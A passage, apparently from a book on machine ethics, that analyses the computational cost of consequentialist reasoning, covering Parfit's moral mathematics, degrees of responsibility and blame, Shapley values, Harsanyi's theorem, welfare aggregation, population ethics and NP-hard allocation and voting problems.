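|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five available, four needed | 20 | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Four available, four needed | 25 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

After both revisions, the shares no longer affect the result. If they always add up to the total, Eva's own share plus every change she makes to the others' shares equals the number of miners saved with her minus the number saved without her. Parfit therefore replaces the view with the simpler principle that the act that benefits people most is the one whose consequence is that people benefit most. A machine applying this principle predicts the total for each option without dividing it into shares.

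If two people shoot someone at the same moment and either shot alone would have killed him, this principle implies that neither shooter harmed him, because neither made a difference. Parfit accepts this, but he calls it a second mistake to infer that neither acted wrongly. An act that harms no one can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone. He defines the group that does the harm as the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. This definition leaves out bystanders, much as the minimality condition of the Halpern-Pearl definition leaves out irrelevant events.

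Finding the group can require a model of how people respond to one another. Suppose X poisons someone, and Y kills him painlessly before the poison works. If Y would have killed him anyway, only X and Y together could have prevented the death, so both belong to the group. If Y killed him only because he was already dying and his death would save someone else, X alone could have prevented the death, so Y does not belong. Sometimes there is no single smallest group. If all five rescuers stand on the platform, the rescue fails only if at least two of them leave, and there are ten possible pairs. Parfit notes that such cases need a further claim. With *n* people, an exhaustive search for the smallest group may have to check 2ⁿ sets.

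### Acts that seem to make no difference

The chapter's best-known example concerns effects that nobody can perceive. Each of a thousand torturers used to raise his own victim's pain from mild to severe by turning a dial a thousand times. Now each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's dial once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit held that these "harmless torturers" still act wrongly, because imperceptible effects can matter and because the torturers together cause great suffering.

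In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) regards such cases as a special threat to consequentialism. Most objections to consequentialism appeal to something other than consequences. Here the acts seem wrong because of their joint consequences, yet judging each act separately by its consequences seems to give no grounds for condemning any of them. One response is to assign each of *n* acts 1/*n* of the bad result. Kagan rejects this "creative bookkeeping" because an agent's share of a joint result does not show whether the agent's own act had any result.

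Kagan's own solution is that the acts do make a difference in expectation. Suppose a shop orders another crate of 25 chickens each time it has sold 25. Only one purchase in 25 triggers an order, so a customer who has no idea how many chickens the shop has sold since its last order has a 1/25 chance of triggering the next one. The expected effect is 1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken, the same as if the shop ordered each bird separately. *Consequentialism and Individual Impact* (2011) gives the general form as a 1/N chance of an effect of size N. Kagan treats imperceptible effects similarly, arguing that if the pain goes from mild to severe, some turn of the dial must make a difference that the victim could report.

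Parfit had used the same reasoning about voting. He put a voter's chance of deciding an American presidential election from a large marginal state at about one in a hundred million, and the country's population at two hundred million. If the better candidate's victory would benefit Americans by an average of *b* each, the expected benefit of one vote is 200,000,000 × *b* / 100,000,000 = 2*b*, so voting is worthwhile if its burden is smaller than that. Dismissing the chance because it is small is another of the five mistakes he identifies.

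This reply works only if the probability of triggering an order is right. Averaged over a full cycle of 25 sales, each purchase adds one chicken to the orders. That average equals a particular customer's expected effect only if the customer is equally likely to be at any point in the cycle. Budolfson argues against the reply in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (2018), partly because supply chains contain buffers that absorb small changes in demand. If waste and spare stock reduce the chance of triggering an order to one in 10,000, the expected effect of a purchase falls from 1 chicken to 0.0025. A machine therefore needs to know something about the supply chain before it can substitute the average for the expected effect.

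Simulation is as slow here as it is for rare harms, because a machine would need to simulate about 300 million elections to have a good chance of producing one in which a single vote is decisive. It can instead calculate the probability of a tie directly from a forecast of the vote, but the answer then depends heavily on the forecast.

Another objection, from the philosopher Julia Nefsky, is that there may be no threshold to trigger. If "severe pain" is vague, there may be no precise fact about which turn of the dial makes the pain severe. Nye argues that the expected-consequences approach can be extended to cover this concern. Nefsky defends a different account in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, where she argues that an act can help to bring about an outcome, and an agent can have a reason to do it for that purpose, even if the outcome would have been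 the same without it.

### Degrees of responsibility

None of these arguments yields a number for each person's part in an effect that has already happened. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, notes that causation is typically all or nothing, although a voter seems less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, express this with a degree of responsibility:

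degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the effect depended on this act alone. If the act is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is 0.

In an 11–0 vote, changing one vote only makes the result 10–1. If five other voters switch sides, the result is 6–5, and each of the remaining six is decisive. So *k* is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. When the actual vote is 6–5, each majority voter is decisive without any switches, so *k* is 0 and the degree is 1. The five voters on the losing side have a degree of 0. After a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter has a degree of 1/501.

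These degrees measure how close each act came to being decisive. They are not shares of the effect, because they add up to 11/6 in the first vote and 6 in the second, rather than to 1. They are useful for other purposes. For example, if every component of a machine has a degree of at most 1/3 for its continued operation, the machine can survive any two simultaneous failures. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, adds that the measure qualitatively matches how people allocate responsibility.

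For a majority vote, a machine finds *k* by counting. In a general causal model, it has to search for the smallest set of changes. It can test whether *k* is at most some number and halve the range after each result, so a model with 1,000 variables takes about ten tests, but each test is hard. Chockler and Halpern used the 2001 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, under which each test is as hard as checking for a single cause. They also proved that computing the degree is as hard as any problem a machine can solve with a logarithmic number of such tests.

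Responsibility in this sense does not depend on what the agent knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame as the expected degree of responsibility, given what the agent believed before acting. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one rifle has a live bullet, but nobody knows which, the marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Computing blame means calculating responsibility separately for every situation the agent considered possible.

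The answer changes if the machine uses information learned after the act. In one of their examples, a farmer's insecticide raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs the neighbour $300. Before anyone falls ill, the expected cost of spraying is 10% of $300, or $30. If the neighbour does catch a cold, there is a one-in-three chance that he would have stayed healthy without the insecticide, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the corresponding damages are $100. Three in ten such neighbours fall ill, so paying $100 to each one who does costs an average of $30 per neighbour, which matches the expected cost.

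### The Shapley value

When the parts have to add up to the whole, a standard rule is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Imagine that the agents arrive one at a time, and credit each with the change in the group's result when it arrives. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders of arrival:

φᵢ = (1/*n*!) · Σ [v(earlier arrivals and *i*) − v(earlier arrivals)], summed over all *n*! orders

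The function v gives the result that each group could achieve.

Suppose three parked robots have trapped Ben, the wheelchair user. Robot C blocks the only ramp out of a courtyard. The ramp leads to two paths, one blocked by robot A and the other by robot B. Ben can leave if C and at least one of the other two move. Let v be 1 for a group of robots that could free him by moving, and 0 for any other group.

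| Order in which the robots move | Robot whose move frees Ben |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | C |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | C |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | B |

C completes the escape in four of the six orders, so its Shapley value is 2/3. A and B have 1/6 each. None of the robots trapped Ben according to the but-for test, because he would still have been stuck if only one of them had moved. Each robot's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because one other robot has to move before its own position becomes decisive. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) uses a case with this structure to criticize the degree of responsibility for ignoring that C belongs to both of the pairs that could have changed the outcome. The paper's own measure builds on the Shapley value and compares agents within one situation, while Chockler and Halpern designed the degree of responsibility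 to be comparable across situations.

| Agent | Difference its act made | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each voter, 11–0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| Each majority voter, 6–5 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| Each of five rescuers, four needed | 0 | 1/2 | 1/5 |
| Robot C | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Robot A or B | 0 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

For the votes, the Shapley values in the table divide the victory among those who voted for the winner.

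Twenty agents can arrive in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders. A machine can instead evaluate each group once, because an agent's credit on arrival depends only on who has already arrived, not on their order. That takes 2²⁰ evaluations, about a million, but the number doubles with each additional agent. Xiaotie Deng and Christos Papadimitriou proved in 1994 that computing the value exactly is #P-complete for weighted voting, in which a group wins if its members' weights reach a quota. The machine in effect has to count the orders in which a given agent's weight brings the group to the quota.

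They also found that Shapley values are easy to calculate when agents interact only in pairs. Each agent's value is then what it achieves alone plus half the value of each pair it belongs to. For the delivery robot's 30 errands, which form 435 pairs, the calculation takes fewer than a thousand additions. Choosing the best combination of such errands is NP-hard in general, so dividing a result can be much easier than finding the best result.

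In other cases, the machine can draw orders at random and average the credits. If each credit lies between 0 and 1, the bound for rollouts also applies, so 18,445 random orders are enough to estimate an agent's value to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, however many agents there are. But with a thousand equal voters, each share is 0.001, and an error of 0.01 is ten times the share. Estimating such a share to within 10% takes about 384,000 orders. Each order requires about one evaluation per agent and gives every agent a credit.

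### Blameworthiness

A machine may also want to know, before it acts, how much blame an act would deserve. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare the act *a* with each alternative *a′*. Let δ be the amount by which *a* makes the bad outcome more likely than *a′* does, or 0 if it doesn't make it more likely. Let c be the cost of an act to the agent. The degree of blameworthiness relative to *a′* is

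δ · [N − max(c(*a′*) − c(*a*), 0)] / N

and the overall degree is the highest result for any alternative. N is a number larger than the cost of any act, and a larger N gives less weight to costs.

For example, six people will die if the agent does nothing. Pulling a lever can't save five of them, but it reduces the sixth person's risk of death from 1 to 0.2. An agent who does nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and 0.8 for the sixth. If pulling the lever would cost the agent 5, doing nothing would cost 0, and N is 10, the 0.8 falls to 0.4. The probabilities need not be the agent's own. A doctor who didn't read a drug's warnings may deserve blame according to the probabilities he would have assigned if he had.

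Because δ is a difference in probability, this measure has the same problem with joint effects as the but-for test. If each of the two factories is certain that the other will discharge, both have a degree of 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss fishermen who exhaust a fish stock, each justifiably believing that the others will overfish. With *n* fishermen, each can have a degree far below 1/*n*, even though the group, treated as one agent, has a degree close to 1. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that Chockler and Halpern's measures could help divide the group's blame among its members, but leave the question to further research.

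To compute blameworthiness, the machine simulates each act in each situation it considers possible. It doesn't have to search for variables to hold fixed, so the time is polynomial in the number of acts and situations. Ten acts and 1,000 situations take 10,000 simulations. If many facts are unknown, the machine has to sample the situations. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that deciding whether an agent intended an outcome is harder (Σ₂ᵖ-complete), though it becomes tractable if only a small, fixed number of outcomes matter to the agent.

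### Choosing an act and assigning credit

A maximizer needs none of these measures to choose, just as it needs no test of causation. It only has to compare the totals that would follow from each of its options, given what the other agents will do. Choosing by Shapley value would bring back the share-of-the-total view. With five rescuers available, Eva's Shapley value for helping the miners would be 20 lives, so she would again leave ten people to die. With four available, it would be 25, so she would abandon a hundred miners to save fifty other people.

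Assigning credit or compensation is a different task, and the difference each act made can be useless for it. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle simultaneously and either rock alone would have shattered it, neither throw made a difference, so payments based on differences would leave the owner with nothing. If payments were divided by degree of responsibility or by Shapley value, Suzy and Billy would each pay $50. Chockler and Halpern point out that under joint and several liability in American tort law, the owner may recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. The appropriate rule depends on the purpose of the payment, which here is to make sure the owner is compensated.

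Some philosophers deny that an agent can choose rightly by considering only the difference its own act makes. Parfit's reasons are the case of the two shooters and coordination problems. Suppose two robots meet in a corridor. They pass quickly if both keep right, slowly if both keep left, and collide otherwise. If both keep left, neither can improve the result by changing sides alone. Parfit holds that an agent in this position should also ask whether a group it belongs to could do better, and whether it could persuade the others. Kagan objects that theories of group duties leave it unclear how a group's duty applies to one member, particularly when it conflicts with what that member should do individually.

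*Doing Wrong with Others* (Baum, 2025) starts from the idea that morality's core function is to coordinate people, so that if everyone acts rightly, they bring about the best result they can achieve together. The usual test, which judges each act separately, does not guarantee this. It permits two factories to pollute if each will do so regardless of the other. Baum proposes a "Multi-Agent Consequentialism", based partly on game theory. He argues that it secures the best joint result in a broad class of cases, but that in some others this result cannot be guaranteed.

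These philosophers want the agent to consider what combinations of acts would achieve, rather than choose by its share of the result. That can take far more computation than comparing its own options. If twenty agents have two options each, a machine that takes the others' acts as given compares two outcomes, while one that searches exhaustively for the best joint result compares about a million.

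## Adding up effects over individuals

An agent choosing alone or as a member of a group has to evaluate the resulting state, and in most states some people gain while others lose. The simplest welfare function is the total of individual welfare, which takes one addition per person. A machine that does a billion additions per second can add up the welfare of 8 billion people in eight seconds. The arithmetic therefore takes little computation, provided that the total is the right thing to compute and the machine has a figure for each person's welfare.

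### Harsanyi's argument for a sum

Mill and Sidgwick took the summing for granted. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for it in 1955, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, restate with little mathematics. His theorem concerns prospects, which give chances to possible outcomes, and it has three premises:

1. Each person's evaluation of prospects obeys expected utility theory.
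2. The moral evaluation of prospects obeys it too.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

Expected utility theory rests on four axioms. Any two prospects can be compared. The ranking is transitive. Adding the same chance of a third prospect to two others doesn't change which of them is better. If one prospect is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the first and third is better than the second, and another is worse. If these axioms hold, each outcome can be given a utility such that the better of two prospects always has the higher expected utility.

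The theorem concludes that moral value is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The delivery example shows why. Let Ana's utility be 1 for a hot lunch and 0 for no lunch, and let Ben's be 1 for no wait and 0 for a long one. A lukewarm lunch is as good for Ana as a 70% chance of a hot lunch and otherwise none, so its utility is 0.7. A short wait has a utility of 0.5 for Ben. On the moral scale, the state that is best for both is worth 1 and the state that is worst for both is worth 0. Let *w* be the moral value of a hot lunch with a long wait, and *v* the moral value of no lunch with no wait. Now compare two coin tosses:

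| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Lukewarm lunch, short wait | No lunch, long wait |
| Second toss | Lukewarm lunch, long wait | No lunch, short wait |

Ana has the same chance of a lukewarm lunch in both tosses, and Ben has the same chance of a short wait. By the third premise, the tosses are equally good. If *x* is the moral value of a lukewarm lunch with a short wait, the first toss is worth *x*/2. In the second toss, heads is worth 0.7*w*, because Ben waits just as long whether Ana gets a lukewarm lunch or the equivalent gamble. Tails is worth 0.5*v* for the same reason. So *x*/2 = (0.7*w* + 0.5*v*)/2, and therefore

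*x* = 0.7*w* + 0.5*v*

The value of the combined outcome is Ana's utility times one weight plus Ben's utility times another.

In *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, Pivato shows what each part of the third premise contributes. If we require only that two prospects are equally good morally when they are equally good for everyone, moral value is still a weighted sum. But some weights may be negative, so that a person's gain makes the world worse. Requiring that a prospect at least as good for everyone is at least as good morally rules out negative weights. The full premise also rules out weights of zero. The weights are unique, up to a common scaling factor, if for each person there are two prospects that differ in value for that person alone. This condition fails if Ana and a flatmate always share the same lunch and like it equally, and weights of 1 and 1 then give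 the same results as weights of 0.5 and 1.5.

Critics have attacked both the premises and the interpretation of the conclusion. Suppose there is one lunch and two equally hungry people. With equal weights, tossing a coin for the lunch is exactly as good as giving it to one of them. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that the toss is fairer. Anyone who thinks it is better because it is fairer has to reject the third axiom for moral evaluation. A machine built on that view can't value each outcome separately and then average the values, because fairness depends on the whole gamble.

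Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem need not be amounts of welfare. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. Two people with 5 units each then have a total utility of about 4.5, while one with 10 and one with 0 have the same total welfare but a total utility of about 3.2. Functions of this shape are prioritarian, meaning that they give more weight to gains for people who are badly off. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the theorem ties this priority to caution about risk. With the square root, 5 units for certain are also better for a single person than an even chance of 10 or nothing. Computing a prioritarian total instead of a utilitarian one takes one extra operation per person, in this case a square root.

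### What the machine has to know about each person

The proof shows that weights exist, but it doesn't give their values or the utilities. A machine could estimate a utility by offering gambles. If Ana prefers a lukewarm lunch to a 50% chance of a hot one, the lukewarm lunch's utility is above 0.5, and the next question can offer a 75% chance. Each answer halves the remaining range, so ten answers determine the utility to within a thousandth. Doing this for 8 billion people, with one outcome each, would take 80 billion questions, ten times the number of additions.

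Even perfect answers leave each person's welfare scale with an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. The zeros cancel as long as the same people exist in every state, but the units still matter, so adding up welfare for *n* people requires *n* − 1 exchange rates between units. Rough values may be enough. In the delivery example, if one unit of Ben's welfare counts as much as *t* units of Ana's, the pavement scores 10 − 2*t* and the park scores 7, so the machine only has to determine whether *t* is above or below 1.5.

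Gustafsson and Kowalczyk review several ways to measure welfare, each of which builds in an assumption:

- Health economists sometimes ask how many people in one condition would balance one person in another. This presupposes that welfare adds up across people, which is what the theorem was supposed to show.
- They also ask how many years in a condition are as good as one year in good health, which presupposes that welfare adds up over a lifetime.
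- Counting the smallest noticeable steps in pleasure gives a common unit, but a more sensitive person then gains more from the same rise in income.

Harsanyi thought that anyone who accepts his premises must act as if they made interpersonal comparisons, even if the facts don't settle them. A designer who enters the weights by hand makes these comparisons explicitly.

The weights can also reflect moral standing. An essay on the website Reducing Suffering argues for a continuous scale instead of a threshold such as personhood, because a threshold can give two almost identical creatures very different standing. A continuous scale adds one multiplication per creature to the sum, but someone has to assign each creature a weight.

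### How the cost grows with the welfare function

Adding up effects takes little computation because each person contributes one term. To compare several options, the machine repeats the sum for each, so ten options and a million people take ten million additions. Stenseke similarly multiplies the number of options by the number of values when each option has several values to add up, such as pleasure, fairness and trust.

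Other welfare functions depend on how people's welfare compares. A rank-weighted function gives the most weight to the worst-off person, less to the next, and so on, so the machine must first sort everyone by welfare. Some functions are calculated from pairs of people. In the most extreme case, every group has its own value, which can't be derived from the values of its members or of smaller groups.

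| Welfare function | Steps to value one state | 30 people | 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total, average or prioritarian | about *n* | 30 | 8 billion |
| Rank-weighted | about *n* log₂ *n* | about 150 | about 260 billion |
| A separate value for every pair | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 435 | about 3.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| A separate value for every group | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,073,741,823 | a number with 2.4 billion digits |

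At a billion steps per second, the computation in the second row takes under five minutes for 8 billion people. The one in the third row takes about a thousand years, even though its quadratic growth counts as tractable.

The machine can sometimes compute a function defined over pairs without going through every pair. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) describes an egalitarian function that subtracts a penalty for inequality from total welfare. The penalty is proportional to the average difference in welfare between two people, multiplied by the number of people. For three people with welfare 2, 4 and 9, the differences are 2, 5 and 7, which add up to 14. The machine can get the same result by sorting the people from lowest to highest welfare, multiplying their welfare by −2, 0 and 2, and adding the products, which gives −4 + 0 + 18 = 14. For *n* people,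 the multipliers run from −(*n* − 1) to *n* − 1 in steps of 2. This moves the computation from the third row of the table to the second.

This shortcut works because one formula covers all pairs. If Ana's welfare affects the value of Ben's in one way and the value of Carl's in another, with no pattern, the machine has to read a separate number for each pair. It would likewise need a separate number for each group, and the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of people. But most pairs may not interact. If each of 8 billion people has a morally important relationship with 150 others, there are 600 billion pairs to examine, which takes ten minutes at a billion pairs per second.

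Reynolds concluded that evaluating acts by hedonism is less complex than evaluating them by consequentialism, and that consequentialism and deontology are in equivalent complexity classes. This ranking depends on the condition each view requires an act to meet. Consequentialism has no single growth rate, because different welfare functions put it in every row of the table.

### Leaving out people who are unaffected

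A machine that uses a total can save most of even the linear cost by correcting only the terms that an act changes, as in the trolley model. It can leave out unaffected people under any separable welfare function, one that ranks two states without regard to individuals who fare the same in both. In symbols, if *Z* is the unaffected population and *X* and *Y* are what the two options do to everyone else, then

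*X* + *Z* is better than *Y* + *Z* if and only if *X* is better than *Y*

The economist Marcus Fleming introduced a principle of this kind in 1952. He valued it because it lets us disregard our ignorance about parts of the world we can't affect, such as any Martians living now. Needing fewer facts is often more important than needing fewer steps, because a machine can add up people's welfare only if it has the numbers.

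Fleming also proved that separability implies addition. We can use a small improvement for Ana as the unit, and divide Ben's and Cat's welfare into steps that are each as good as that improvement. By separability, a step for Ben has the same moral value however well Cat is doing, so the value of a state is the number of steps in it. The proof requires at least three people, a complete and transitive ranking, and some continuity. A designer who wants to ignore unaffected people in every choice is therefore nearly committed to a sum, though it may be a sum of the square roots of people's welfare rather than of welfare itself.

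Rank-weighted functions aren't separable. Suppose the weights are 1/2 for the worst-off person, 1/4 for the next, 1/8 for the next, and so on. Tarsney and Thomas compare an option that gives two people welfare 99 each with one that gives them 98 and 1,000. If nobody else exists, the second option is far better, with a value of about 299 against 74. But if there are also ten unaffected people at 100, the first option is better by about 0.03, because the person with 1,000 now ranks twelfth instead of second and gets a weight of only 1/4,096. To rank the options, the machine therefore needs the number of unaffected people at each welfare level.

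When every option has the same number of people, average welfare ranks the options in the same order as total welfare, so the machine can again ignore everyone unaffected. When the number differs between options, the machine also needs the number of unaffected people and their average welfare. It can store these two numbers and reuse them for every choice, which adds almost no computation.

### The objection from ancient Egypt

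Those two numbers are hard to find. Suppose a couple could have a child with welfare 6. The child raises the average if everyone else who has ever lived has an average welfare of 5, but lowers it if that average is 7, in which case a machine that judges by average welfare rates having the child as the worse choice. The answer may therefore depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, which seems irrelevant. Jeff McMahan raised this objection in 1981, and Parfit added the Egyptian example in 1984.

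Kalle Grill proposed a different function in reply. It takes the average welfare of the people born in each period, such as a year, and adds up these averages, so the Egyptians no longer affect the value of a child born today. Economists use similar sums in climate models, partly because they are convenient to compute. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, argue that Grill's function avoids only the most literal version of the objection. A woman in ancient Mesoamerica would still have to consider the Egyptians, who were her contemporaries across an ocean nobody could cross. If animals count, a couple might have reason to avoid conceiving in a year when large numbers of cicadas hatch. And under relativity theory, there is no objective fact about which people in distant galaxies were born at the same time as people on Earth.

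They also show that the function can prefer a state in which everyone is worse off. Here is an example with three people:

| | Born in period 1 | Born in period 2 | Sum of averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First state | Ian 10, Jo 6 | Kim 2 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Second state | Ian 9 | Jo 5, Kim 1 | 9 + 3 = 12 |

Each person loses one unit, but moving Jo's birth to the later period raises both averages. Neither a total nor an ordinary average could rank the second state higher. This defect is serious because designers might adopt the function for convenience, and a machine would compute it quickly and correctly and still recommend harming everyone.

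A more moderate response is that unaffected people sometimes matter. Some egalitarians object to inequality only between people who trade with one another or belong to the same political community. Tarsney and colleagues accept that such a view isn't separable but don't find it implausible in the same way, since the child's neighbours, unlike the Egyptians, seem relevant. The machine then needs to gather facts only about the neighbours.

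Tarsney and Thomas show that the practical difference between averages and sums shrinks as the unaffected population grows. If *N* unaffected people have average welfare *c*, adding *k* people with average welfare *a* changes the overall average by

*k*(*a* − *c*) / (*N* + *k*)

When *N* is very large, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the average ranks the options by *k*(*a* − *c*). This sum counts each new person by the amount their welfare exceeds *c*. Suppose *c* is 5, and the machine can add either ten people at 8 or one person at 20. The sums are 30 and 15, so adding the ten people ranks higher. Averaging gives the same ranking when there are more than eight unaffected people.

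The two functions then agree, but the machine still needs a value for *c*. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real unaffected population is much larger than present-day humanity, and mention that the Earth has held quintillions of insects and other animals at any recent time. If insects have welfare, *c* depends mostly on their average welfare. For egalitarian functions, the corresponding sum can depend on the whole distribution of welfare among the unaffected. The geometric weights in the last example never approach a sum of ordinary numbers. As the unaffected population grows, they come to give absolute priority to the worse off.

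### States that contain different people

Many choices affect who will exist. In Parfit's best-known case, a woman can have a child now whose life will be difficult but worth living, or wait and have a different child with a better life. If she doesn't wait, the second child will never exist, so no child is worse off, and a machine that compares states person by person will count no loss.

Tarsney and Thomas avoid this problem by describing a population only by how many individuals it has at each welfare level. The total is the sum, over all levels, of the level multiplied by the number of individuals at it. The machine doesn't have to match individuals in one state with individuals in the other, and it chooses the better life.

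A machine that gives extra weight to losses must match each person in one state to the same person in the other. Suppose two states each contain three people, with welfare 4, 6 and 8, but the people are different. If the machine pairs people at equal levels, nobody loses. If it pairs 4 with 6, 6 with 8 and 8 with 4, two people gain 2 each and one loses 4, so the second state looks worse. With ten people in each state, there are 3,628,800 possible pairings. The machine could find the one with the smallest total loss by sorting both groups by welfare, but when the people are different, no pairing measures what anyone actually lost.

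There may not even be a clear answer to whether two individuals are the same person. Thornley describes a scientist, Mina, who can create either a duplicate of a dead man, Tut, or an entirely new person, Bukayo, who would have a slightly better life. Nobody else is affected. If it matters whether an existing person's life resumes or a new life begins, a machine judging Mina's choice has to decide whether the duplicate is Tut. A function that depends only on welfare levels ranks creating Bukayo higher whether or not the duplicate is Tut.

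If the options lead to different numbers of people, somebody also has to decide which lives are worth 0 before the totals can be compared. Adding 1 to the welfare of each of *n* people adds *n* to the total, which can change the ranking unless every option has the same *n*. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, there are 10 billion people with welfare 1. One option raises them all to 2, and the other creates new people at 1.5. By the total, creating people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion of them. By the average, it is never better, because the first option gives an average of 2 and the second stays below 1.5 however many people it creates.

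Ranking populations by total welfare implies that, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Critical-level functions avoid it by subtracting a positive constant *c* for each person, which makes adding lives below that level bad. They remain separable and take one more subtraction per person. Ranking by average welfare also avoids it, but can make adding one life not worth living better than adding two that are worth living. Tarsney and colleagues note that if ten people have welfare 10, adding one person at −1 gives an average of 9, while adding two at 1 gives 8.5.

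### Ignoring small effects

A designer might save work by telling the machine to ignore any effect on a person smaller than a cutoff *c*. Let δᵢ be the effect on person *i*. The error is the sum of the effects left out. Each is smaller than *c* in size, so for *n* people

|error| < *n* · *c*

This bound is nearly reached when all the omitted effects are just below the cutoff and point the same way.

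Suppose a software update would save 1,000 engineers 100 hours each but take 30 seconds from each of two billion users, and the machine counts only people's time. If it ignores effects of less than one minute per person, it leaves out every user, counts a gain of 100,000 hours and approves the update. The users would lose about 16.7 million hours, and this cutoff allows an error of up to about 33 million hours. To keep the error below the engineers' gain, the designer would have to lower the cutoff to 0.18 seconds. If the machine compares two options by measuring each against a baseline, the two errors can have opposite signs, so the largest possible error in the comparison is twice as large.

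Random effects partly cancel. If each user were equally likely to gain or lose up to a minute, independently of the others, the typical error would grow with the square root of *n* and be at most about 745 hours. But one act usually affects similar people in similar ways, as the dial does when it adds imperceptibly to every victim's pain.

A cutoff also saves less work than it seems to, because the machine can skip a person only after establishing that the effect on them is small, which often requires predicting the effect. If the machine already has an estimate that each of two billion users loses about 30 seconds, it can calculate their total loss with one multiplication, so skipping them would save almost no work.

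### Finding the best distribution

Finding the best state can be much harder than valuing a given one, even with the same welfare function. Ten people can share 30 indivisible goods in 10³⁰ ways. But if each person's welfare is the sum of the values of the goods they receive, the machine can maximize total welfare by giving each good to whoever values it most, just as it can judge errands one at a time if they don't interact. This takes 300 evaluations, one for each pairing of a person and a good.

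If the aim is instead to make the worst-off person as well off as possible, the machine can still easily value a given distribution by adding up what each person has and taking the minimum, but finding the best distribution is NP-hard. Suppose two people value parcels by weight, and the parcels weigh 80 kilograms in total. The worse-off person can get 40 kilograms only if some selection of parcels weighs exactly 40, and deciding whether such a selection exists is the parcel problem, which is NP-complete.

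Computer scientists call this the Santa Claus problem, after the task of making the least happy child as happy as possible. According to *Online Algorithms for the Santa Claus Problem* (2022), Bezáková and Dani proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the worst-off person more than half of what the best distribution would give them. This result applies when people value the goods differently and the number of people can grow. When the number of people is fixed, polynomial-time methods can come as close to the best distribution as the designer wants.

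Bezáková and Dani also found a method that falls short of the best distribution by at most the value of the most valuable single good. If the best distribution gives everyone at least 40 and no good is worth more than 10 to anyone, the method gives everyone at least 30. If one good is worth 40 to someone, the guaranteed minimum drops to zero. *Santa Claus meets Makespan and Matroids* (2023) describes it as entirely plausible that some polynomial-time method always achieves a fixed fraction of the best, but nobody had found one for the general problem by then.

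Maximizing a total also becomes hard if the value of a bundle of goods isn't the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose people bid for bundles, and the machine has to choose the non-overlapping bids with the highest total. This is NP-hard, because a machine that could always do it quickly could also quickly solve a standard NP-hard problem, in which a host wants to invite as many people as possible from a list on which some pairs refuse to meet. The host prints one ticket for each of these pairs and one for each person. Each person then bids 1 for the bundle of all tickets with their name on them. Two people who refuse to meet both need the same ticket, so the host can accept at most one of their bids. The highest total of accepted bids is therefore the size of the largest group the host can invite.

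The welfare function in this example is still a sum over people. The problem is hard because of how one person's goods combine, and the only hard step is finding the best set of bids. Given a list of accepted bids, the machine can check that they don't overlap and add them up in polynomial time.

### When only rankings are known

Sometimes a machine knows only how people rank the options, without knowing by how much they prefer one to another or how they would choose between gambles. It then has no utilities to add up. It can still count how many people prefer one option to another, but majorities can run in a circle. Suppose seven residents rank three options:

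| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 2 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y by 5 to 2, Y beats Z by 5 to 2, and Z beats X by 4 to 3. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) proposed that in such cases we choose the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options in people's rankings to beat every other. X needs one swap, in the ranking of a resident who puts Z just above X. Y and Z need two each, so X wins.

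John Kemeny's rule selects a complete ranking that has the fewest disagreements with the residents' rankings. To score a ranking, the machine counts the residents who put each pair of options in the opposite order, then adds up the counts. The ranking X, Y, Z has 2 + 2 + 4 = 8 disagreements, and each of the other five rankings has at least 10.

John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that determining the winner is NP-hard under both rules. For Kemeny's rule, scoring a ranking is easy because it only requires counting pairs. The difficulty is that the number of rankings rises from 6 for three options to 3,628,800 for ten and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty. The number of residents matters much less. With three options and a million residents, the machine counts the majority for each of three pairs once and then compares six rankings.

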